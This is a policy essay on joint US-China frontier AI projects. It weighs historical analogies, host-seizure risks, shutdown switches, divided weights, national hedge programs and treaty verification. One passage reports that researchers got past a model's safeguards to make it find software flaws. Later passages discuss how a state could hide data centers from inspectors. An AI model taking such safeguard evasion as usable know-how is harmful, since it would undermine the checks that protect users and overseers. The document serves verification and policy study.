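ITER is an experimental reactor under construction in southern France. It is meant to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, can supply energy on Earth. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They govern the project together and share its results, which makes it the clearest case of rivals pooling a technology.

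Reagan and Gorbachev proposed working together on fusion energy at their Geneva summit in November 1985, in the last of the 13 points in their joint statement. According to ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna*, Gorbachev wanted to ease the Cold War through cooperation in a field with no military implications. His scientific adviser, Evgeny Velikhov, added that fusion was one of the fields in which the Soviet Union could work with any country on equal terms.

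Some American officials still objected. Charles Newstead, a fusion physicist at the State Department, recalled "shouting matches" in the White House with colleagues who feared that the project would give away the secrets of Reagan's missile shield. Judged by the three questions, fusion had almost no strategic value, since commercial fusion power seemed decades away, but the project only narrowly got past the security officials.

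ITER progressed slowly. Design work began in 1988 and the final design came in 2001, according to ITER's *History*. The United States left in the late 1990s and returned in 2003, the year China and South Korea joined. The members signed the treaty to build the reactor in November 2006, 21 years after the summit. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies are on track to outpace it. Goldstein and Salib's joint AI laboratory would work only if it stayed the best in the world, and ITER has not stayed the best even in a field that had little competition until recently.

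### Particle accelerators

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to study subatomic particles. Its founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results. Anyone can read those results, so excluding a rival state keeps very little from it.

The Soviet Union never joined CERN. When its delegates informally suggested joining in 1955, CERN turned them down, partly because it was not admitting new members at the time. Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto describe Soviet suspicion of CERN in *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*. A deputy minister, Boris Vannikov, warned that the United States would exploit CERN's work and that Switzerland might not stay neutral in a crisis. In 1956 the Soviet Union and ten other socialist countries founded their own laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow.

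The two laboratories then began to exchange staff. CERN records that its member states approved the visits in December 1959 "provided they were reciprocal", and three physicists from Dubna arrived the next July for six months. The cooperation grew after the Soviet Union built an accelerator at Serpukhov that was more than twice as powerful as CERN's. Under a 1967 agreement, CERN supplied equipment for the new accelerator, then the most powerful in the world, and European physicists got to use it.

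Shipping the equipment was harder than exchanging the physicists. The equipment included 22 commercial components from six countries, and CERN had to ask governments for permission to export some of them. The European governments agreed, but Hof and colleagues found that the United States blocked a laser and similar items. British computers for the Soviet laboratory caused a dispute between Britain and the United States that drew in the CIA, according to *Investigating CERN's Science Diplomacy in the Midst of the Cold War*. The accelerator had no military use, but Soviet engineers could have used a good laser or computer elsewhere. American officials were therefore judging each component by what the Soviet Union could do with it outside the project.

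Each laboratory still kept its own machines and decided what to build next, so none of this was pooling. In 1974 Robert Wilson, who directed the American accelerator laboratory Fermilab, did suggest merging it with CERN and Serpukhov under one "super-council". Physicists also spent years discussing a world accelerator that all three sides would build together. Governments never agreed to either plan. Hof and colleagues blame a mismatch between what physicists wanted and the geopolitical gains governments sought. The United States later started building a giant accelerator of its own but never finished it.

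Particle physics had little military or commercial value, but the rivals still didn't pool it because leadership in the field brought prestige. Low strategic value may make pooling possible, but it isn't enough to persuade governments to do it.

The exchanges survived the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 but not Russia's invasion of Ukraine. CERN began cutting ties with Russian institutions in March 2022 (Meduza, *Concerning CERN*, 2024), and its agreement with Russia ended on 30 November 2024, according to the Russian science outlet T-invariant. Russia remains in ITER. One likely reason is that it is a full member and makes parts of the reactor, so the other members would find it much harder to continue without it.

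### Measuring each other's bombs

The boldest technical cooperation of the Cold War concerned nuclear weapons. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They hadn't agreed on how to check the limit, and the US Senate hadn't ratified the treaty. By the 1980s the two countries had accused each other of cheating about 160 times. Each estimated the size of the other's explosions using earthquake sensors thousands of kilometers away.

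American scientists had a more accurate method called CORRTEX. They lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and measured how fast the shock wave traveled along it to calculate the explosion's power. To use it on a Soviet explosion, they had to work at the Soviet test site. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other measure one nuclear explosion on its territory, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The measurements agreed well, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

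Both sides were careful to share only the measurement. Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a discussion among American participants, describes how the two teams designed devices to stop the cables from picking up classified information. The leader of the Soviet technical team shipped in two oscilloscopes that could have recorded how the bomb performed, which the agreement did not allow, apparently just to show off Soviet technology. Both delegations included intelligence agents, according to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004).

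In a 1988 statement held by the Reagan Library, the White House said it wanted to persuade the Soviet Union to accept CORRTEX, a method for measuring the power of nuclear tests, and that the United States had to keep testing its weapons. The CORRTEX experiment was therefore a step toward restraint rather than pooling. It shows that rivals can cooperate even in their most secret field if they share only a part with little strategic value, such as a way to measure a rival's bomb that doesn't help a country build a better one.

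### Counterexamples

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The technology was new, but the locks made an accidental war less likely without making Soviet bombs more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues also note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

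Britain's sale of Rolls-Royce jet engines to the Soviet Union in 1946 and 1947 is a harder case for the claim, because Britain was selling current military technology to a country that was fast becoming its enemy. The engines were among the best in the world, and Soviet engineers copied them for the MiG-15, which fought Western aircraft in Korea a few years later. However, this was a sale rather than a joint program, and the result helps explain why later governments set up export controls.

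In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China, then its ally, a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make one. As the two countries became rivals, the Soviet Union refused in 1959 to send the bomb, and it withdrew its advisers the following year. China used what it had already learned and tested its own bomb in 1964.

AI itself is a counterexample. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field. Americans and Chinese were working together on current technology that turned out to be very valuable. But a company ran the laboratory and published the results, and neither government yet treated AI as a major strategic concern.

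The International Space Station also relied on rockets, which have obvious military uses, but Russia was desperate for money and the partners mostly contributed finished parts rather than designs. None of these cases involved governments jointly developing a current technology that they knew to be valuable for war or profit while they saw each other as rivals.

### Which parts of AI are safe to share

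A frontier model has high strategic value on all three questions, because armed forces can use it, companies already sell it, and a partner can copy it. Some of the work around the model is much less sensitive.

Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of AI safety research in which rivals might cooperate, and rated each on four risks. The areas are verification (checking claims about AI, such as how much compute a training run used), protocols (agreed procedures, for example for reporting incidents), infrastructure (including shared software and computers for safety research) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do).

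| Area | Makes AI more capable in general | Helps a rival catch up or pull ahead | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

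The researchers concluded that verification and protocols are the best areas for rivals to work on together. Writing down procedures that everyone already knows reveals little. Verification is slightly riskier, because inspectors in a data center might notice weaknesses in its security, and a partner could hide a flaw in the checking tool and use it to cheat later. The researchers suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

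They also warn that safety research can make AI more powerful. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers is a safety technique that also improves the model's performance. Testers trying to find the limits of a model's abilities found that telling it to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some of their products. Tests for dangerous abilities can also expose secrets, since a good test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon requires expert knowledge of such weapons.

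These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and some are low because the researchers assume partners will avoid sensitive topics. Verification, for example, carries little risk of helping a rival if partners check only facts that both already know. The study also doesn't estimate how much good the cooperation would do.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that American and Chinese experts exchange methods for testing models before release, including tests of whether they can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda, even for defending against cyberattacks, because such access is "politically radioactive" in Washington. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar approach in 1988, when they shared methods for measuring nuclear tests but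 not their bomb designs.

### Do small projects lead to bigger ones?

Supporters of small projects argue that these projects build the trust needed for larger ones. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *A Star Is Waiting to Be Born* predicted that joint fusion work would help sustain better relations between the superpowers. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result of the Joint Verification Experiment was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

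A more cynical view is that leaders choose these projects because they commit nobody to anything important. William Martin, a Reagan aide, called fusion "the only tangible product agreed upon" in Geneva. Both governments could announce a joint fusion project without giving up any missiles, and the United States could later leave it for several years without harming its own security.

Some projects did grow, but only within fields of low strategic value. Fusion scientists held exchanges for decades before ITER. At CERN, six-month visits led to joint experiments at Serpukhov, and by 1975 to an agreement giving Soviet physicists access to CERN's next big accelerator.

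The best evidence that cooperation can grow to include more sensitive work comes from the nuclear weapons laboratories. After the 1988 experiment, Soviet weapons scientists proposed joint research, and in October 1990 they showed American colleagues around Arzamas-16, the secret city where the Soviet Union had built its first atomic bomb. The American participants believed that the friendships formed through these contacts made the later work possible. But Los Alamos did not sign its first contracts with Arzamas-16 until October 1992, ten months after the Soviet Union collapsed. By then Washington had a new reason to cooperate, since it feared that unpaid Russian weapons scientists would take their skills elsewhere.

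The laboratories began joint physics experiments in 1993 and then worked together to secure Russia's nuclear materials. The security program grew from $2 million to $45 million and from one Russian institute to eight. The early contacts helped both sides act quickly once politics allowed it, but the program expanded when Russia was weak and no longer a serious rival. It also involved guarding nuclear materials together rather than designing weapons.

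Some AI proposals depend on a similar expansion. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes that a small group of companies and countries first develop secure chips and data centers together, then safety research, and only then more capable models. He puts security first mainly because thieves could otherwise steal whatever the partners built. The early stages resemble work that rivals have shared before, but the last would require them to pool a technology of high strategic value, which no earlier project between rivals has done.

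## Where the computers would stand and who could seize them

If rivals built frontier AI together, the data centers would have to be on some country's territory. That country's government would control the power lines, the police outside the building, the visas of foreign staff and the courts that would hear any complaint. A partner with an equal vote on the project's board would still control none of these. The host would be most tempted to use this control when the project had just finished a model that could decide the race.

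A host could seize the project by sending in troops or by ordering the operator to obey it alone. It could also deny the partners access to the model while leaving their ownership untouched. Or it could apply slow legal pressure by freezing accounts, suspending directors or tying up a partner's claims in court for years. Delay is unusually harmful in AI because the model would be long out of date if a court took two years to restore a partner's access.

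The US government might not need a new law to take over a project on its soil. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. The government might use a monopoly on compute to stop frontier training elsewhere in the country, though experts dispute how much the Act would allow without approval from Congress or the courts.

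### Iran's share in a French uranium plant

Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain founded Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium for power stations. The plant stood in France, and the other partners would buy its fuel without learning how to make it. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the shah of Iran lent France $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant, and the loan entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment.

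Iran broke the deal first, after its 1979 revolution. The new government had little interest in nuclear power, so it canceled the agreement and stopped paying. It then demanded its loan back. France replied that Iran owed money for the canceled orders. The case report *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (1984) covers a claim for damages in the French courts and an attempt to freeze the loan repayments due to Iran.

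In 1991 France and Iran were about to sign a settlement when Iran asked for enriched uranium, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. The two governments settled at the end of that year. Iran received $1.6 billion, including interest, but prices had more than doubled since 1974.

Iran also kept its shares. It owned 40 percent of a holding company that owned 25 percent of Eurodif, or a tenth of the plant. But the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take any uranium. Iran was entitled only to a dividend, which France was by then blocking under UN sanctions. Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran.

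Because Iran walked out first, this is weaker evidence of a host's bad faith than Iranian officials claim, but it does show that a partner can keep its share of a plant for decades and get almost nothing from it. Eurodif operated under French law alone, whereas Urenco, a similar British, Dutch and German company, is based on an international agreement. A joint AI project would presumably have a treaty too, which would strengthen a partner's legal claim, but the host would still control the building.

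When Russia later offered Iran a joint enrichment plant on Russian soil, Iran was reluctant and cited Eurodif as a reason to make its own fuel.

### The Dutch intervention in Nexperia

Nexperia makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. It is based in the Netherlands, but the Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked an emergency law that allowed him to block or reverse the company's decisions while production continued. The Dutch government said the aim was to keep crucial knowledge and production in Europe (*Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025).

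In October an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang Xuezheng, who controls Wingtech, as a Nexperia director. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that the court also put nearly all of the votes attached to Wingtech's Nexperia shares under independent administration. Wingtech still owned Nexperia but could no longer run it. The Dutch government said that it had no part in the case and that members of Nexperia's own board had brought it.

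China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and Honda had to stop making some cars. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Beijing lifted the ban after Trump and Xi met in late October, and that the Dutch government gave up its powers in November as a "show of goodwill". Retaliation may have helped change the government's mind within two months. But the court later ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended.

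Meanwhile, Nexperia's Chinese arm said the Dutch headquarters had interrupted shipments of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, and headquarters said the Chinese arm was ignoring instructions. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that, according to the officials the Dutch court appointed, the Chinese subsidiaries have in effect separated from the rest of the company.

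A court in Dongguan, China, has frozen 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. The Amsterdam court has ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the order has no legal effect in China. Each court can enforce its rulings on the half of the company in its jurisdiction, so winning a case in one country has not restored control of the other half.

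### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would have to switch off both models for all customers, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality quickly.

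Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, cited the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make the model find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models could find the same flaws.

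On 26 June the government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and everyone else who had lost Fable 5 got it back the next day, after 19 days without it.

The order made no exception for allies, so it covered British and Japanese users as well as Chinese ones. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

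The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had consistently not treated remote use of cloud software as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but only after access had stopped. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the lawsuit to 23 June, 11 days after the letter.

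These foreigners were customers rather than partners, and a treaty could oblige Washington to keep access open. But a president who thought a model was dangerous in foreign hands could still cut off access at once, before any legal dispute was resolved. The episode is good evidence that a host can deny access quickly, but weaker evidence about seizure, since the government did not take the models for itself.

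### Spreading the data centers

MacAskill's plan for Forethought puts half of the data centers in the United States, partly to win the US government's consent and partly because electricity is cheaper there than in many of the other founding countries and the supply is easier to expand.

Spreading the data centers across countries stops any one government from capturing all the hardware. If the partners also have the weights, they can keep using the model after the host cuts them off. But the United States would still have half the project's machines, probably most of its staff, and every private data center it could requisition. A host that seized a finished AI model could use it the same day. Under the atomic plan of 1946, which also spread its plants across countries, a country that seized a plant was expected to need about a year to produce a bomb.

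### Shutdown switches

With a shutdown switch of the kind MacAskill proposes, the partners can destroy what the host seizes, but they can't use the switch to get their share. It therefore deters only a host that believes the partners will use it.

Suppose the project is worth 100 points and the United States is entitled to 52 of them. If it seized the project, it would get all 100, unless a partner shut everything down and it got nothing. It would expect to gain from seizure if it thought the chance of a shutdown was below 48 percent. If its legal share were 75 points, any chance above 25 percent would deter it. A generous share for the host therefore makes the shutdown switch a stronger deterrent.

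Britain might not use it, because the prime minister would have to wreck an enormously valuable project and enrage the country's main ally, for no direct gain. Having several holders helps somewhat. If each of the eight other founders had an independent one-in-ten chance of acting, there would be a 57 percent chance that at least one did. But allies would probably hesitate for the same reasons, so the true figure would be lower.

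China would be more likely to use a switch, since it might prefer that nobody had the model rather than the United States alone. That also makes Washington less likely to give China one. If China had secretly overtaken the project at home, it could shut down the joint data centers and lose little. Each extra switch also gives hackers another target and increases the chance of a mistake.

The host's engineers could also find a simple off switch and disconnect it before their government seized the computers. A better design would have the chips stop working unless each partner regularly renewed its permission. Even then, the host would have years of physical access to the chips and could look for a way around this, and stopping them wouldn't erase any copies of the AI that the host had already made.

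Switches are too drastic for lesser abuses. No government would destroy the project over 19 days without access or a blocked dividend, so a host could exploit its partners in small ways with little fear of the switch.

### Divided weights

MacAskill's other safeguard, dividing the encrypted weights so that six of the nine founders must agree to unlock them, may not be technically feasible, although splitting the key is easy. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to do this so that any six of nine holders can rebuild the key, while five together learn nothing.

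Dividing the weights protects a stored model much better than one in use, because chips need the weights in readable form while they train or run the model. During that time, the weights are inside the host's building. Some processors encrypt the data they are working on, but researchers with physical access to the hardware have repeatedly found ways around such protections.

Encryption works best when combined with shutdown switches. If a shutdown also cleared the chips' memory, the host would be left with encrypted files that it couldn't reload without its partners. It would still have the engineers who knew how to train the model, so it could probably build another within months. The safeguards would only delay the host, but a few months may matter a great deal near the end of a race.

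Dividing the weights also gives partners a new way to deny each other access. If unlocking the model takes six of the nine founders, any four can lock everyone out. In a project with only two members, both would have to agree, so the United States and China could each block the other's use of the model. Neither country's army would want to depend on a system that its main rival could withhold in a crisis.

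### Would any site satisfy both?

By the UN panel's count, the United States and China together have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, so a neutral host would have to build nearly everything from scratch. If Belfield is right, a large training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of electricity.

Hosting the main data centers would be very difficult for Switzerland or Singapore, each of which uses only about 6 or 7 gigawatts of power on average. Switzerland hosts CERN's headquarters and has a long tradition of neutrality, although it adopted European sanctions against Russia in 2022. Singapore has good relations with both Washington and Beijing but very little land. Either could more easily host a secretariat or a testing laboratory.

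The Gulf states have the energy and the money to host the computers. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts. But several Gulf states host American bases, and they need American permission to buy the most advanced chips, so Beijing would probably regard a data center there as American. Washington has long worried about Gulf companies passing technology to China.

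A small host would be less likely than a superpower to use the model to dominate others, but it would also struggle to resist a superpower's demands. Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) notes that the Dutch intervened on the same day the United States extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, a group that included Nexperia. The Dutch government said its order was not directed at any other country, and the timing doesn't prove that Washington was behind it, but the timing would still make Beijing warier of a site in Europe.

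Equal data centers in the United States and China, each with a full copy of the weights, would avoid the need for a neutral host. A government that seized the data center on its own soil would gain no model that the other lacked. But training one model across two sites separated by the Pacific would be slower than training it in one place. If the partners instead trained each model at one site and then copied it to the other, the country with the training site would have it first.

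The two governments would also have to decide how much each half of the project should depend on the other. Nexperia's halves needed each other's wafers and factories, so each could disrupt the other during their dispute. Self-sufficient halves would avoid such disruption, but either country could then leave and continue alone, which brings back the commitment problem.

Beijing would be more likely to accept matched halves than any other site, because it would physically hold its share. Washington might find them the hardest to accept. Even if the project built new data centers instead of dividing the existing American stock, half the chips would go to China, and Washington is tightening its restrictions on selling chips there.

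## National programs kept alongside a joint project

Two countries with matched data centers could each carry on alone if their partnership broke down. A member without such a site could protect itself with a hedge, a national AI program kept running in case the joint project fails or a partner betrays it. A government may want a hedge even if it intends to keep the deal. If it closed its own program and its partners then expelled it, it would have to start again from very little, and the country's best engineers would probably be working for the joint project, perhaps abroad. It might also need a new data center. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows 12 months.

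### Three kinds of hedge

A member with an open national program tells its partners that it will keep training its own models. The program keeps engineers in practice and leaves the country with a usable model if its partners cut it off. But it also improves the member's outside option, so the member can demand a larger share or threaten to leave. It also competes with the joint project for chips and researchers. Each government would be tempted to keep its best people at home, and a partner that noticed this would have less reason to send its own.

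Under a military exemption, members develop general models together but do military work separately. Nearly every government would insist on one, since no navy would let its main rival watch it train a system for finding submarines. But the same chips and methods can train a general model, and foreign inspectors couldn't enter a classified data center, so the partner would have to trust the host's account of what it was training there.

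A hidden program breaks the agreement if the agreement forbids training outside the project or requires members to declare it. A government that would rather comply may still start one because it can't be sure its partner hasn't, much as Stalin kept building his bomb during the atomic talks of 1946. If both governments reason this way, both will cheat, even if each would prefer that neither did. Discovery would probably end the project, but suspicion alone could lead the partner to start a secret program of its own.

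### BeiDou and Galileo

When China joined Europe's Galileo satellite navigation project in October 2003, it already had its own navigation satellites in orbit. The preamble to their agreement, which appears in the UK government's *Co-operation Agreement On a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2007), acknowledges how advanced China's BeiDou program was.

China's agreement with Europe on Galileo covered research, manufacturing and marketing. It in effect exempted military uses by leaving out Galileo's encrypted government signal, its security features and all classified information. China could get these only through a separate agreement. The Chinese army couldn't count on Galileo for a protected signal, so it had good reason to want China's own system, BeiDou, whatever happened to the partnership.

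China committed €200 million to Galileo. Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* reports that by 2007 China had lost its role in major decisions, because of European security concerns and because a plan to finance Galileo partly with private money had collapsed. By then China had begun work on a second system, BeiDou-2, according to *EU-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System*. "We were invited, and then we were uninvited," said Gongling Sun, who represented a state-owned Chinese space company in Europe.

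By 2009 Galileo was behind schedule and BeiDou-2 was progressing rapidly. China also planned to broadcast on the frequencies that Europe wanted for its encrypted signal, which European officials called a major security problem. Brian Weeden, a former US Air Force officer, thought China was retaliating for how Europe had treated it.

The hedge served China well, since losing its place in Galileo did not leave it without a navigation system. Europe's willingness to sign also shows that a partner can accept a hedge it knows about. BeiDou may have contributed to the break by making Europe more willing to exclude a partner that was building a competitor, but *Inside GNSS* doesn't give that as a reason.

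The comparison with AI is weak in an important respect. Several navigation systems can operate side by side, and most phones now use more than one. A country that finishes its satellites second does not fall under the control of the country that finished first. Members of a joint AI project would worry much more about a partner's separate program if they believed that the first country to build a certain model could dominate the rest. China was also a minor participant that Europe could do without, whereas a US-Chinese project would lose its purpose if either country left.

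### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had renounced them in 1969 and was destroying its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the convention while greatly expanding its program, which ran for about 20 more years and used genetic engineering to make germs more useful in war. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision to expand between 1969 and 1971.

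Distrust was one reason for the Soviet program. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing such weapons. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known better but did not necessarily tell the decision-makers.

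Ambition at home also drove the Soviet biological weapons program. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen well behind the West. Colleagues credited him with saying, perhaps apocryphally, that the Communist Party would refuse to pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon. Some officers thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, but they lost the argument. AI researchers whose national program was about to close would have a similar motive for warning their leaders that the other side was cheating.

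The convention allows defensive research, and the program used this as cover. Its managers told outsiders that an institute did civilian work, and told employees with some clearance that it was developing defenses. At one institute, only about 30 of 4,200 employees had the clearance to know that the work was offensive. A military exemption in an AI treaty could provide similar cover.

The convention also has no inspection system. American officials complained repeatedly after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and Soviet officials denied the accusations. Western governments learned how large the program was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation in 1992.

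A great power can therefore hide a very large program for 17 years if nobody is entitled to inspect it, and it may keep the program going even after its rival has stopped. But the Soviet Union was evading a ban rather than hedging against the failure of a joint project. The deception also did the United States fairly little harm, because it considered biological weapons of limited military use and still had its nuclear weapons. A hidden AI program would be easier to find, because a large AI data center needs as much electricity as a town, whereas a germ factory can pass for a vaccine plant. But the AI program might not have to stay hidden for nearly as long.

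### How quickly a small hedge catches up

Suppose a joint project trains a new model today, and one member keeps a national program as a hedge, with 5 percent of the project's compute. The national program can't train an equally capable model yet, but better algorithms reduce the compute needed each year. It can match today's model once algorithms are 20 times as efficient. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, this takes ln 20 / ln *g* years.

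| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Hedge with 1% of the compute | With 5% | With 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

These are the times needed to match a fixed level of capability. The joint project would have advanced in the meantime, so a national program kept as a hedge would still be behind. That might not matter much if the level it had matched was already high enough to win a war or automate AI research.

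The calculation assumes that the hedge program has the best algorithms, that these work as well in small training runs as in large ones, and that the program's compute doesn't grow. If its compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, as the training compute of notable models has, the 2.7 years would shrink to 1.2. A hidden program would struggle to buy chips that quickly.

Researchers disagree widely about how quickly AI algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate by comparing models' test results with their training compute and release dates. For the models with the best algorithms, it estimates that efficiency improves about ninefold a year, with a range from threefold to 40-fold. At the ninefold rate, a national program with 5 percent of the joint project's compute would need 1.4 years to match the joint project's current models.

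*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of only about 2.1 a year, which would mean a wait of four years. It also attributes 88 percent of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs. A small national program kept as a hedge would therefore benefit less from new algorithms than the joint project did, and the times in the table may be too short. However, the paper's estimate relies on extrapolation and covers progress only up to 2023.

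A member with a hidden national program would also have advantages over an outsider. Its scientists would learn the project's methods at work, and the hidden program could train on the joint model's answers. If the member held the weights, it could copy the joint model and continue training it. MacAskill's plan to encrypt and divide the weights would make this much harder, while Goldstein and Salib's plan would give each country its own version of the model.

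### Making the joint laboratory too good to beat

Goldstein and Salib think secret programs would be pointless as long as the joint laboratory stayed the best in the world. They propose keeping it ahead by hiring the best researchers from both countries, paying the highest salaries and building up the world's largest stock of compute.

A joint laboratory might not stay the best. MacAskill warns that bureaucracy could make an international project fall behind its competitors. Goldstein and Salib would merge only one leading company from each country, so the others might continue as open national programs. They expect government money and regulatory support to keep the joint laboratory ahead, but this is plausible only if both governments are willing to favor it over their other companies for years.

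A hidden team could also use everything its countrymen learned at the joint laboratory while sharing nothing in return. It would usually be behind because it had far fewer chips, but a single important discovery could put it ahead without the other country knowing.

The plan would supply the chips for a secret national program. Each country would get about half of the chips that run the models, and most of these chips can also train models. A country that diverted a tenth of its half to a secret program would have about 5 percent of the total for that program.

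A national model can be well worth having even if it is second-best. A country that fears being cut off from the joint project needs a model good enough to keep its economy and army working. Arguments against racing in secret therefore do little to weaken the case for keeping a national program as insurance.

### Banning training outside the project

MacAskill's plan for Forethought would ban training outside the joint project, so states could not keep national frontier programs as a hedge. The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, giving it enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments. A tenfold advantage in compute would last 2.1 years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and about one year if they became nine times as efficient. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt frontier development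 altogether. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because a limit on compute alone would gradually lose its effect.

How well a ban works depends on how well compliance can be checked. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the checking into tracking new chips, monitoring known data centers and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are technically feasible, since very few companies can make advanced chips, and inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site as a last resort. They don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

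Finding hidden data centers is the weak point in checking for secret national programs. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One satellite-image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

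Those limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a government concealed a site, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. If the joint project had a million chips, a 5 percent hedge would have 50,000, which is within that range. Their figures rest on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

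A state may also be able to hide the power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the largest naval reactors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that spreading the work across many small sites would make it even harder to detect. Its suggested remedies include inspecting suspicious buildings and checking the records of suppliers of specialized data center parts.

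Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a country could secretly train a frontier model on 100,000 chips under the sea. They found that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would not. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the work about every three hours. Satellites and ship tracking could also reveal the construction, since only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, though the site would be hard to detect once it was running. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites or data centers disguised as factories more likely hiding places.

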